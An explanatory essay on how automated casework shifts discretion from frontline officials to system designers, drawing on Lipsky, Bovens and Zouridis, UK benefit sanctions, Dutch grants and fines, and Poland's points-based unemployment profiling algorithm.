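# How automated casework moves discretion from frontline officials to those who design the system

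## Frontline discretion and the checks on it

Automated casework is the use of software to decide individual cases in public administration, or to help officials decide them. A case may be a benefit claim, a tax return, a traffic fine or a visa application. Large agencies handle thousands of these under the same rules. They once relied on caseworkers, officials who read each file, sometimes met the person and decided the outcome. Software now does much of that work, but the law still leaves choices open, and system designers increasingly make them. These designers are the programmers, analysts, legal specialists and managers who turn law and policy into software. Caseworkers often remain formally responsible for results they can hardly change.

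Discretion is the freedom of an official or designer to choose between outcomes that the law permits. Researchers studied it in welfare offices, courtrooms and police cars decades ago, when people still decided nearly every case. It is hard to judge what automation has changed without knowing what they found.

### How routines become policy

The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave this research its central term in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). A street-level bureaucracy is an agency, such as a school, police force, welfare department or lower court, whose frontline officials deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over their cases. Lipsky argued that these officials' decisions, their routines and the ways they find to cope with pressure add up to the policy that citizens experience, whatever the legislature intended.

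The argument starts from frontline officials' working conditions. They have too little time and too few colleagues for the work, and extra staff seldom close the gap because a better service attracts more demand. Their goals are vague or conflicting, and their performance is hard to measure. Most of their clients cannot go elsewhere, so the agency loses little when a client is dissatisfied. Lipsky cites an observer of one American court who found that it dealt with 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less.

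More rules do not necessarily relieve the pressure on officials, and can leave them with more choice. Welfare regulations in the United States were so extensive, and changed so often, that officials could apply only the most basic ones consistently and had to choose among the rest.

Officials cope by rationing their attention, lowering their idea of what the job can achieve and sorting clients into types they know how to process. Even an appointment system can ration help, because a wait can reduce the number of clients without anyone having to refuse them. In one legal aid programme, about 40 percent of the eligible clients who received an appointment for the following week did not keep it. Some of their problems may have gone away, but Lipsky thought it just as likely that people could not come or had concluded that the office would not help them.

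Lipsky argued that frontline officials need some discretion because many situations they face are too complicated for a programmed response, and because citizens want compassion from the state as well as impartiality. Officials also resist losing it. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, adopted a rule meant to end staff choice over who lived where. Applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused would go to the bottom of the list. The plan failed. Staff who wanted to go on favouring elderly white tenants stretched the exceptions, told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies, and processed everyone else routinely. Files went missing, and project managers hid vacancies.

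Officials in Boston used their discretion in prejudiced ways, but discretion can also be used to help clients. The rules of American veterans' hospitals barred doctors from treating outpatients, so doctors registered these patients as awaiting admission and treated them anyway. When the hospitals began to permit outpatient care, those registrations fell sharply.

Lipsky recognized that frontline officials' discretion has limits. Legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and the categories of people who are eligible, and some frontline jobs, such as handling gun permit applications, involve little choice. A later critique, *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management*, faults the theory for paying too little attention to managers, who have significant discretion of their own and shape the conditions in which frontline staff use theirs. This is a fair criticism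 of the theory's emphasis, but Lipsky did recognize that discretion could move. When American welfare departments separated decisions about income support from social work, partly to limit what caseworkers could decide, he asked whether the reform had eliminated discretion or only shifted it to other employees.

### Discretion on paper and in practice

Such a question is hard to answer partly because "discretion" has two meanings. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, separates discretion as granted, the freedom that a rule maker gives to those who apply the rules, from discretion as used, which is what officials do with that freedom. Hupe also takes a related distinction from the social work scholar Tony Evans, between *de jure* discretion, the recognised authority to decide, and *de facto* discretion, the power to act because nobody effectively controls the actor. The Boston rule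 left housing staff with little *de jure* discretion but plenty of *de facto* discretion.

Researchers most often quote the American lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis's definition, under which an official has discretion wherever the "effective limits" on official power leave a choice between courses of action, including doing nothing. The word "effective" makes this definition wide, because it includes choices that the law forbids but nobody prevents. Lawyers more often mean only the choices that the law allows. Within this narrower meaning, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished a weak sense of discretion, in which the official must use judgement to apply a binding standard, from a strong sense, in which no standard set by a higher authority settles the matter.

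How much freedom the law gives officials also varies by country. Hupe notes that French officials commonly have to fill in broad rules themselves, whereas German legislators tend to write more of the detail into the law.

### A missed appointment

In Britain, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, may have to attend regular interviews about finding work. If a claimant misses one "for no good reason", the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can impose a sanction, a cut in the benefit. The DWP's *ADM Chapter K2*, part of a manual for the officials who make these decisions, contains worked examples with invented claimants.

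Jeremy missed an interview on a Wednesday in August 2015 because he confused it with another appointment a week later, around a bank holiday. Ada, a single mother of three whose former husband had stopped paying maintenance, missed hers the following day. She had just received a letter saying that her electricity would be cut off, and she forgot the interview while spending the day on the phone and at her parents' house trying to find the money. According to the manual's answers, only Ada had a good reason.

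The official first has to choose which facts count. Both claimants had good attendance records. Jeremy's counted against him because he had come in every second Wednesday for months, so he should have known when the next interview was. Ada's counted for her, as a sign that the lapse was out of character. An official could reasonably have argued the opposite in either case.

Vague terms also leave officials discretion. Parliament did not define "good reason", so the working test is whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would probably have acted as the claimant did. DWP tells officials to picture someone of the same age and experience. This is discretion in Dworkin's weak sense, because officials have a standard to apply but two conscientious officials could still disagree about Jeremy's case.

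Finally, an exception may apply. Officials can temporarily suspend a claimant's obligations, for instance after domestic violence, and they have further discretion to do so where someone's needs make the obligations unreasonable. If Ada's work coach, the caseworker who sees her regularly, had known of her troubles and used that discretion earlier, there might have been no interview to miss. DWP acknowledges that staff sometimes fail to grant such relief when they should, and that some claimants don't mention their difficulties until they face a sanction.

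Agencies were narrowing choices like these long before software did. Another set of staff instructions, *Fail to attend*, includes a table of acceptable good reasons. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform group JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, goes further and recommends putting the list into legislation, with an open category for any other situation the official considers reasonable. A list makes it harder for an official to overlook a valid reason, but it also gives whoever writes it a part in deciding every later case. The open category is there because no author can foresee every case.

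### The older checks on officials

Lawyers and politicians worried about the power of frontline officials long before automation, and with reason. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how Dutch officials once awarded student grants. They judged whether each applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and sometimes had to estimate the income of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts. One girl got less than a boy would have because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

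Over the twentieth century, states built up several layers of control over this kind of power:

- **Statute.** Officials may act only on the basis of law, and general principles such as equal treatment and proportionality limit how they use the room that the law leaves them.
- **Hierarchy.** A superior signs the decision, or takes over cases outside the usual pattern. Some Dutch municipalities also had a lawyer check welfare decisions before they went out.
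- **Internal objection.** A citizen can ask the agency to look again. Dutch law obliges agencies to offer this.
- **Courts and tribunals.** Judges outside the agency review whether the decision was lawful.

Courts correct individual mistakes and also settle how officials must interpret the rules. In *S v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2017), the Upper Tribunal held that "good reason" means the same as the older legal phrase "good cause". This required officials to follow the principles that earlier judges had developed for the older phrase.

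The protection is limited, however. A British claimant can appeal only against what the DWP's *ADM A1* calls an outcome decision, such as the end of an award, and generally not against the findings that led to it. The manual's example is Sandy, who claims as a single person until an official concludes that she lives with a partner in full-time work. Sandy can dispute that finding when she appeals against losing the benefit, but she cannot challenge it separately.

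All these checks also rely on an identifiable official having made the decision. A superior signs a subordinate's work. If someone objects, a senior official reviews what a junior one did, and a court may ask whether the official who decided had an open mind and looked at the relevant information. In *Bureaucracy*, the legal scholars Raso and Adelmant argue that both internal and external review depend on a hierarchy in which people can trace a decision, and that anyone who goes to court must know whom to name.

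That name is usually a department's or a senior office holder's, not that of the person at the desk. In Britain this follows from the *Carltona* principle, from a 1943 Court of Appeal judgment, that officials decide on behalf of the minister, who could not decide every case in person. Ada's decision is legally the minister's, but an official with suitable training and experience has to make it. DWP lets outside contractors set appointments for claimants but does not let them judge a claimant's reasons for missing one.

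### Degrees of automation

The role of software in this arrangement can vary widely. Under full automation, software handles the whole case without an official. Norway pays child benefit this way. Raso and Adelmant describe how software finds recipients in government databases and pays them without an application form.

Under partial automation, software decides some cases, or one part of a case, and officials decide the rest. Canada's visitor visa system, for example, automatically makes a favourable finding for applications it classes as low-risk and leaves the others to an officer. Applicants who never deal with a human decision maker are better off under this system, whereas a Universal Credit claimant with a problem may struggle to reach one.

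Decision support is the mildest form of automated casework. An official still decides, and software supplies information, a calculation or a recommendation. A recommendation is an outcome or score that the official may formally reject, and doing so is called an override. Some welfare offices use software that calculates the benefit and drafts the letter, but the result depends on how the caseworker describes the applicant's circumstances in it.

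Bovens and Zouridis use a similar scale, from full human involvement in individual cases to none, to describe how whole agencies change in three stages. Within one agency, though, the degree of human involvement can vary between decisions. Software calculates a Universal Credit payment from earnings that employers report to the tax office, while an official decides whether the same claimant had a good reason for missing an interview. The formal label can also mislead, because decision support produces the same outcomes as full automation would if officials never override its recommendations.

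### What human review is for

Formal human review is a step where the rules require a person to check or approve an automated result. The review may happen before the result takes effect or only after someone objects. Legislators and agencies want it for three main reasons.

The most obvious purpose of human review is to catch errors. Data may be wrong, or a rule may produce a result that nobody intended. A reviewer who sees only what the software used is unlikely to notice such errors, so reviewers need other sources of information and the time and authority to act on them. The old manual procedure already reflected this. DWP tells officials who are considering a sanction to search the claimant's history and messages, and not to rely on the work coach's referral alone.

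Review should also give the person a hearing. Raso and Adelmant point out that good administration is slow partly because officials need time to listen to the people a decision will affect. Listening brings out facts that are not in any database. DWP learned about Ada's electricity bill because her work coach phoned and asked.

The remaining purpose is to make someone answerable for the result. A signature achieves this on paper and takes much less time than rereading the file or talking to the claimant. An agency can therefore end up with nominal review, meaning formal human review that has little or no effect on outcomes. The official who signs then takes the blame for a decision that other people or software in effect made.

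These purposes can also conflict in the design of a system. According to the Canadian immigration department's impact assessment, as reported in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the country's visa system, officers keep their discretion and will not learn the rules behind the sorting or see the system's analysis of an application. This protects the officer's judgement from the software's influence and makes the officer more plausibly responsible for the decision. But an officer who cannot see why the software sorted an applicant as it did is badly placed to notice a mistake. Finding mistakes is left to the people who carry out the system's peer review, bias tests and quarterly checks, and they do not decide individual applications.

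## How case decisions moved from officials to software

Canadian visa officers still decide many applications themselves, but officials in some Dutch agencies have almost stopped deciding routine cases. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis described this change in three stages. A street-level bureaucracy first becomes a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials handle cases through software that structures or proposes the decision. It then becomes a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides routine cases and staff work on the system instead.

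### Three kinds of agency

Bovens and Zouridis compared the three as follows:

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of software | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| What it does | Records data | Assesses cases and moves them along a virtual assembly line | Runs and controls the whole process, and communicates with citizens |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
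| Backbone of the organisation | Caseworkers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal regime | Open rules, ample discretion | Detailed rules, little discretion | Detailed rules, no discretion in carrying them out |

A system-level agency still employs people. Some build and maintain the system, including lawyers who work on its rules, and others manage production. Others deal with the public, by staffing a help desk or handling complaints and objections. The "none" in the table applies only to routine cases, because an official looks at a case when a citizen objects. The remaining discretion lies largely with the system designers.

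### Student grants

The officials who once awarded Dutch student grants knew most of their applicants. The group stayed much the same from year to year. Officials sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing, or asked a dean about their progress. The education ministry regarded a grant more as a favour than as a right, so it felt free to decide who got one and how large it was.

The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first mainly to store students' details and print officials' decisions. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed the decision and an official accepted or rejected it. Officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they merely pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

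In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in great detail, and the department became an independent organisation called the Informatiseringsbank. Form processors replaced the officials who had awarded grants. They typed in the students' paper forms, and the computer made and printed the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student formally objected, and the organisation kept a few officials for this.

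Within about ten years, students were complaining in large numbers, and managers concluded that the organisation was no longer focused on them. Staff were unhappy with what had become conveyor-belt work. Different schemes ran on different computer systems, so the same person could appear in several. A reorganisation around 1996 set out to combine the systems. Students also increasingly entered their own information by floppy disk, modem or internet, which made the form processors unnecessary as well.

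### Why one automated step leads to another

Bovens and Zouridis found that nobody had openly debated whether officials should stop deciding cases. Politicians and managers approved rule changes and investments in computers, and the agency changed gradually. The technology drove some of this change, because an agency that automates one step has to standardise the steps before it.

An agency that wants a computer to lay out and print its letters needs templates, and each template needs a matching category of decision. Officials then have to sort cases into those categories by a standard method. That method determines exactly which information the agency needs, so the agency can collect it on a standard form. An official could once estimate a family's income from a shopkeeper's poor accounts, but a program that calculates grants needs an amount entered in a box on the form. Applicants can fill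 in a standard form on their own, so the agency no longer needs an official to collect the facts.

Software was not the only cause. The grant scheme was also expanding, and a department with many more applicants might have standardised its work anyway. By the time the 1986 Act laid down the assessment in detail, officials had already given up most of their discretion in practice.

### Traffic fines

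Traffic fines changed much more abruptly. Until 1990 speeding was a criminal matter in the Netherlands, and several people could judge the same offence in turn. A police officer who stopped a speeding driver might give only a warning, depending on the impression the driver made. A ticket was legally an offer to avoid prosecution by paying. If the driver did not pay, a public prosecutor reviewed the case and usually proposed a higher amount, but could also lower it or drop the case. A subdistrict court judge came next. Each of them could consider circumstances such as the driver's reason for speeding, any earlier offences and whether the speeding had been dangerous.

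This system took a lot of work, and if a driver ignored the court's fine as well, usually little happened.

Police forces and prosecutors computerised their records from the late 1970s, but people still judged the cases. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these traffic offences into administrative law and introduced a large information system. A camera photographs the number plate, and police staff enter the data and send them to the Central Judicial Collection Agency (CJIB), whose computers generate and send the fine. A prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals, which few do. CJIB staff check addresses and handle payments that the computer cannot process, but they make no legal assessment.

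The fine depends on the speed, not the circumstances. Before 1990, a driver who could show that a traffic sign had been missing might have persuaded the prosecutor to reduce the fine. According to Bovens and Zouridis, the new law did not allow this. The CJIB did not at first expect to deal with the public, and its penalty notices gave no telephone number.

The two histories do not fit the table exactly, because Bovens and Zouridis classed both the student finance organisation of 1986 and the early CJIB as screen-level, although computers in both already made routine decisions without an official. When the organisations later moved to the system level, their staff turned to improving the systems and linking them to those of other agencies. The bigger change for students and drivers had come earlier, when officials stopped judging their cases.

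### Where officials are most likely to give way

Speeding fines suit software because the law has an if-then structure. If a car exceeds the limit by a certain amount, its owner owes a certain fine. Programmers can turn a rule like this into a decision tree fairly easily. Other laws set a goal or list interests that an official must weigh, and these are much harder to program. The British rule about missing an interview "for no good reason" is also hard to program. Bovens and Zouridis expected the move to software to go furthest in legal cultures that value certainty and formal equality, as in much of continental Europe, because laws there often spell out the criteria and the exceptions.

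Automation also depends on how the work is organised. Software saves more in an agency where many people do similar work, and a central agency can use one system for all its cases, whereas numerous independent offices are under less pressure to develop one. Even in a large agency, automation requires legal experts and system designers to form a dominant coalition, backed by managers who want efficiency.

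These conditions reinforce one another. Once an agency introduces software, it comes under pressure to centralise, make its rules more formal and standardise its work, which makes the next system easier to introduce. Detailed if-then law is therefore both a cause of automation and partly a result of it.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to "decision-making factories", large agencies that process thousands of individual cases within a legal framework. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way. In *Automated Discretion* (2020), Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens kept the same limit but noted that software had begun to influence where police forces send their officers. The change was uneven even within one tax administration, where computers had almost completely taken over the assessment of individuals but officials with discretion still handled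 part of the work on small and medium-sized businesses.

### How much software decides now

The 2020 update added two Dutch cases, which van Eck had studied in 2015 and 2016. One was child benefit, a payment that does not depend on the parents' income. When parents register a birth, the municipality's record goes to the Social Insurance Bank (SVB), where a computer prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77 percent of cases. Officials decided the rest, because the system had flagged a risk of fraud or because the family had ties abroad and the database lacked information. After the first decision, the computer adjusts the payment automatically, for instance when the child turns six or when a sibling is born.

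In the other case, income tax, computers decided about 90 percent of the 11 million returns submitted each year, and officials handled those that risk rules had picked out.

The share of child benefit decisions made fully automatically has since risen to 90 percent, according to SVB's *Child benefit*, an entry last changed in October 2024 in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. The real increase may be smaller or larger than this suggests, because the 2014 figure covers decisions on applications and the newer one covers decisions in general.

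Belastingdienst, the tax administration, checks more than 12 million income tax returns a year against fixed selection rules, according to its entry in the same register, *Income tax selection module (selection module IH)*. If none of the rules finds a problem, an assessment follows automatically. According to Belastingdienst's position paper on risk profiling, *Risicoprofilering in handhavingsbeleid*, this happens to the great majority of returns. The administration's annual plan, *Jaarplan 2026*, includes the further aim that after 2035 people's tax payments will happen automatically and at the right moment.

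Decisions about student grants have also moved from officials to software. At DUO, the agency that now runs student finance, algorithms determine whether and when a student is entitled to money, and how much. DUO paid student finance to 965,000 people in 2021 and describes most of its dealings with the public as automatic and unnoticed.

The systems for child benefit and income tax are technically simple. Both use fixed rules that people wrote, and the tax module does not learn from earlier cases.

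Zouridis and colleagues expected officials to lose their discretion over individual cases in the long run, though faster in some places than in others. Recent experience at SVB makes this outcome less certain. SVB (2026) reported that in 2025 it made about 92 percent of its domestic child benefit decisions on time, but only 48 percent of those with an international side. If a parent lives or works in another European country, staff have to establish which country pays first and wait for information from abroad, and they may have to repeat this when a seasonal or agency worker changes jobs. SVB's *Introductie kindregelingen internationaal* (2024), a presentation for the Dutch Senate, describes the work on child payments as often simple and automated, but increasingly complex and manual.

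More manual work suggests that the cases left for people are not simply dwindling as the software improves. It does not necessarily mean more discretion, because much of the work is establishing facts, and an official who has them may have no choice about the result.

The same presentation compares child benefit with the *kindgebonden budget*, a second payment for children that does depend on income. Software calculates both. Fewer than 1 percent of those entitled to child benefit fail to receive it, and SVB seldom has to reclaim money. For the income-dependent payment, 7 percent miss out and the rate of recoveries is 33 percent. The state pays this money as an advance and settles the amount afterwards, so a family whose income changes may have to return some of it. Automation seems to work best when legal rules depend on facts that the state already has and that seldom change.

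### The case for automation

Under the old grant system, two students in the same position could receive different amounts because different officials read their files. A computer that calculates grants ignores whether a student can sew or came by car, and drivers cannot argue their way out of a fine when a camera records the offense. Zouridis and colleagues concluded that automation had made large agencies fairer in many respects, because the prejudices of individual officials no longer affected who received public benefits. Designers could still program a biased rule, which the software would then apply to everyone. But they would have to write the rule down, and citizens can challenge a written rule more easily than an unspoken office habit, provided they can find out what it is.

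Automation is also much faster. The offices that Lipsky described never had an afternoon to spend on each file, so it would be wrong to compare automation with an official who does. The Dutch tax administration, Belastingdienst, has three years to settle each year's returns. It argues that having employees collect and assess all the data would be less efficient and more prone to error. SVB says that automation lets it help parents sooner, ask them for less information and leave staff free for cases that need individual attention. Agencies have an interest in presenting their systems well, but the very small number of parents who miss out on child benefit supports SVB's account.

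There is some evidence that the legal quality of decisions also improves. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on expert systems, programs that apply legal rules to the facts of a case. In agencies like those in the two Dutch histories, decisions were legally much sounder when the system fully supported them. Most errors occurred when it supported only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis concluded that the screen-level bureaucracy might be only the third-best option. If they are right, an agency that automates part of a decision and keeps an official as a safeguard could do worse than one that automates all of it.

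The change also answers the economist Friedrich Hayek's fear that welfare-state officials, with their wide discretion, would end up ruling the people they were supposed to serve. An agency that carries out the legislature's rules exactly, with no room for an official's moods, should have reassured him.

But equal treatment in calculating a payment does not guarantee equal treatment in the checks that follow. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents actually did so. Independent investigations found indirect discrimination in home visits that affected more than 10,000 current and former students, who had to repay their grants. Many were also fined. DUO began repaying the students in 2025 and is now reviewing how it selects people for checks, including its use of algorithms.

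### The charge of rigidity

Treating everyone alike can be unjust when their circumstances differ. Bovens and Zouridis argue that excessive rigidity is a kind of arbitrariness, as favouritism is. A system that ignores relevant facts treats different cases as if they were the same. If a camera recorded both at the same speed, someone rushing an injured child to hospital would receive the same automatic fine as someone racing a friend.

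An agency loses the information that would tell them apart when it replaces a conversation with a form or a photograph. Software can use only the kinds of facts its designers provided for, and it has no way to take in a phone call like the one to Ada.

SVB holds that a claim's outcome is the same whether a person or an algorithm assesses it, because both follow the law. For an ordinary child benefit claim this is probably right, since the rules leave little to judge. The argument also answers some of the criticism of traffic fines, because the 1990 law fixed the amounts and an official applying them by hand would have to be just as rigid as the computer. But the argument is incomplete, because automation also creates pressure for laws that leave less to judge. If a legislature removes an exception because software cannot handle it, officials and computers will reach the same result, but citizens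 who would have qualified for the exception will have lost it.

Bovens and Zouridis also saw a risk to the legitimacy of government. In their view, the law should let people argue about how a general rule applies to their own situation. In an automated agency, that argument starts only after the decision, and only if the person objects. Most drivers pay, perhaps because they accept that the fine is right or because they don't think disputing it is worth the trouble. Bovens and Zouridis's proposals for making the system less rigid included hardship clauses, which give an agency the legal power to depart from a rule when its result would be unjust in a particular case.

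The complaint behind the 1996 reorganisation of student finance persists. In its annual report for 2025, DUO admits that the distance between the agency and the people it serves is sometimes still large. It has set up an internal network where staff share what they know about fitting decisions to individual circumstances. In the same year, the National Ombudsman asked DUO to reconsider five complaints, including one about a request for individual treatment that DUO had not handled properly.

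## Turning law into code, and who decides what it means

Dutch student grants and speeding fines were fairly easy to automate because legislators had set out the conditions and amounts in detail. Other laws give officials only a goal, such as offering each unemployed person suitable help. Before software can apply a law like this, someone has to decide what "suitable" means and which facts show that help is suitable.

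Bovens and Zouridis compared the specialists who make these decisions to legislators, because they write general rules rather than judging individual cases. In Poland, however, researchers who studied a system for sorting the unemployed found that ministry officials had made most of the important choices, many before parliament passed the law.

### What a programmer needs to know

Even an if-then rule like the one for speeding fines leaves programmers a few details to settle, such as how to round the measured speed. The British rule about missing an interview "for no good reason" would need much more work. Designers would first have to replace the vague term with a list of acceptable reasons. They would then need to give each fact its own field on a form, such as a menu for the reason and a box for the date. Ada's threatened power cut, her unpaid maintenance and her day of phone calls might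 all have to go under "domestic emergency".

If several facts matter at once, designers also need weights, which are numbers that set how much each fact counts, and a cut-off, the total at which the outcome changes. They would have to decide, for example, how many points a good attendance record is worth. In the DWP manual, a good record counted for Ada and against Jeremy, which a single fixed weight cannot do. Designers also have to decide whether the software should pass unusual cases to an official or force every case into one of the listed categories.

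Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, describe two views of turning law into code. Some computer scientists see it as representing the law, and think a program can improve on the original because it removes ambiguity. To keep the program faithful to the law, Trevor Bench-Capon and Frans Coenen recommended in 1992 giving it the same structure as the legislation, with a precise link between each provision and the code based on it. Programmers can then find the code to update when parliament or a court changes a rule.

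Other scholars, including Mireille Hildebrandt, call this work translation, because the meaning of a rule can change when it is turned into code. When a programmer settles an ambiguity by choosing one meaning, an official can no longer choose another when a case requires it. Denmark has tried to avoid the problem by drafting "digital-ready" laws, with simpler rules and fixed terms that software can apply easily.

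On either view, the law comes first and the software follows. In Poland it happened largely the other way round.

### Poland's three profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort everyone who registered as unemployed into three groups, called profiles. Caseworkers could override the recommended profile but did so in fewer than 4 percent of cases, although some entered answers with a particular result in mind.

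People in profile I, supposedly the most employable, mainly got help finding vacancies. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, including training, subsidised jobs and money to start a business, if the local office had the funds. In return, they had to cooperate with the office and could lose all their entitlements if they did not.

People in profile III, supposedly the least employable, had no right to the regular programmes. The law provided for special ones, but few offices ran them. But people in this group did not have to look for work, and they kept the free public health insurance that comes with registering as unemployed in Poland.

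The law gave little guidance on who belonged in which profile. The statute required only that the help be appropriate to the person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed 15 factors under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market". The factors ranged from age and education to a person's reasons for registering. The regulation did not specify how much any factor counted or where one profile ended and the next began. A court later read the rules as leaving employment offices to weigh the factors case by case.

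The software replaced that judgement with 24 questions. It took the answers to eight of them, such as age, sex and time out of work, from existing records. A caseworker chose the other 16 answers from fixed lists while interviewing the person. The software recommended a profile only after every question had been answered.

Many details disappeared in the process. The regulation referred to "reasons" for registering, in the plural, but the questionnaire allowed only one main reason. Another question, about what made it hard for the person to find work, listed 23 answers, but people in the pilot mentioned obstacles that were not among them, including homelessness and a criminal record. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd*, suggest the designers left out an "other" option because the software could not have processed it. In the researchers'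 2019 survey of staff from 190 offices, 61 percent said the lists failed to cover the person's situation in at least half of their interviews.

The questionnaire also raised the demands on claimants. "Readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", one of the 15 factors, became a question about what people would do to improve their chances of finding work. The answers included moving house, working abroad and working without a contract. Claimants had no legal duty to do any of these, and labour law entitled employees to written terms. The ministry's handbook nevertheless treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of the right attitude.

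### From answers to a profile

Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points supposedly meant that the person was less employable. The software added up the points for distance (D) and readiness (R) separately, then multiplied each total by a fixed weight (*a* for distance, *b* for readiness). It compared the combined score, in outline *a* × D + *b* × R, with fixed boundaries.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person*, describe a simpler calculation with a single total out of a possible 155 points. People with more than 22 points went into profile II and those with more than 59 into profile III. The two descriptions would agree if both coefficients were 1.

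Marta is an invented claimant, but the points in her table come from the real questionnaire.

| Marta's record and answers | Points |
|---|---|
| Is a woman | 1 |
| Is 50 or over | 5 |
| Has no more than lower-secondary education | 8 |
| Has been out of work for two years or more | 6 |
| Speaks no foreign language | 7 |
| Lives in a village far from employers | 5 |
| Registered mainly for health insurance | 4 |
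| Would not have registered if she already had insurance | 4 |
| Thinks the office should find her a job | 7 |
| Has not prepared a CV or cover letter in the past month | 4 |
| Cannot tell when she could start work | 8 |
| Would take a minimum-wage job only under certain conditions | 1 |
| All other answers | 0 |
| **Total** | **60** |

With the cut-off at 59, Marta goes into profile III. She cannot get training or a subsidised job, but she keeps her health insurance without having to look for work. If the designers raise the cut-off by one point, she moves into profile II, although neither she nor the law has changed. She can then apply for both kinds of help, but she may lose everything, including her insurance, if she does not cooperate. A man with the same record and answers would score 59 points and be in profile II even with the original cut-off.

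### Where the points came from

A team of ministry staff, together with managers and caseworkers from eight employment offices, discussed and drew up the questions, the possible answers and the initial points. They relied mostly on their own experience and did no statistical analysis at this stage.

A statistician joined later, and the points changed. The aim was not to predict more accurately who would find work. It was to raise Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the questions in a test go together. For a test with *k* questions, the formula is:

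alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − the sum of the variances of the individual questions / the variance of the total score)

If people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others, the total varies a lot and alpha is close to 1. Test designers usually want at least 0.7. Changing the points for an answer also changes the variances, so designers can raise alpha without learning anything new about the test takers.

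In the 2013 pilot, alpha for the readiness questions was 0.395, and it rose above 0.7 after repeated changes to the points. Alpha for the distance questions was still below 0.6 in late 2014, although further changes raised it to 0.661 in a simulation.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues argue that alpha was the wrong measure. It suits a test such as mathematics, where one underlying ability affects all the answers. No hidden "distance from the labour market" determines how old people are or where they live. Some of the resulting points were odd. Speaking no foreign language counted 7 points against a person, while being out of work for one to two years counted only 2.

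The ministry did not properly test whether the profiles matched people's prospects or needs. It took the lack of mass objections from staff and the small number of overrides as signs that the tool worked. Yet it acknowledged in its own documents that staff avoided overriding the software.

### Deciding the proportions first

Unlike the points, the cut-offs were meant to divide the unemployed in proportions that officials had chosen before analysing any data. About 60 percent were to be in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others. Officials tried different versions of the formula on the pilot data until one produced roughly this split. An internal report justified the proportions by "practical, economic and strategic considerations".

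In principle, designers can easily do this by ranking everyone in the pilot by score and setting the cut-offs to produce the chosen shares. But a person's profile then depends partly on how other people scored, although the law had tied help to individual needs.

In 2015 the ministry changed the target to 15 percent, 70 percent and 15 percent, again by adjusting the formula, without consulting parliament or the public. The ministry estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than 10 percent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

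The system never achieved either split. At the end of each year from 2015 to 2019, about 2 percent of registered unemployed people were in profile I, 63 to 68 percent in profile II and 29 to 35 percent in profile III. The formula would have kept producing the planned shares only if people profiled later had scored much like those in the earlier data. Part of the gap may also come from using year-end figures, which leave out people who found work quickly and left the register. Either way, the group with almost no access to help was about twice as large as the ministry had planned.

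### The algorithm came before the law

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur compared the dates of the technical work with those of the legislation:

| Date | Algorithm | Law |
|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | Work begins | |
| January 2013 | The team has a first version, with points | |
| July 2013 | A pilot starts in 24 offices | The ministry publishes the draft statute |
| December 2013 | The team finishes the questionnaire and calibrates it to 20–60–20 | The ministry publishes the draft regulation |
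| March 2014 | | Parliament passes the statute |
| May 2014 | | The minister issues the regulation |
| 2015 | The ministry changes the target to 15–70–15 | |

One team member recalled working "a bit in the dark" because the outlines of the law were top secret. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that the algorithm probably shaped the regulation's list of factors, rather than the other way round.

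The ministry had practical reasons for working this way. Before the reform, about 90 percent of unemployed people belonged to a group with legal priority for help, but in 2011 fewer than 13 percent received any. Getting more money was politically difficult. The ministry also could not tell local offices whom to help, because they had belonged to local government since 2000, but it could supply the software they all used.

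The algorithm also offered a way around a law the ministry had failed to change. Many officials believed that people registered as unemployed only to get health insurance. The ministry had tried to separate insurance from registration, but the finance ministry would not agree. The questionnaire instead gave extra points to people who said insurance was their main reason for registering. Some members of the team openly described the algorithm as a remedy for bad law.

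The ministry kept the questions and points secret, arguing that unemployed people would otherwise manipulate their results. Part of the material leaked, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog group, won a court case in 2016 to obtain the algorithm. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal found the profiling rules unconstitutional because the types of personal data involved should have been listed in the statute, not just in a regulation. The government ended profiling in 2019. But the Tribunal's objection was procedural, and parliament could have met it by moving the list of data into the statute, without changing the points or the planned proportions.

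### Who gained the power

Zouridis and colleagues had assumed that ministers and their departments, like parliament and the courts, would lose power to technical specialists. In Poland, the ministry's managers and its labour market department had the most influence over both the algorithm and the draft law, followed by representatives of the employment offices. The statistician had some freedom, but only within a narrow task that the ministry had set. The evidence is unusually good because the researchers had internal reports and interviews with 12 people who took part in the technical or legislative work.

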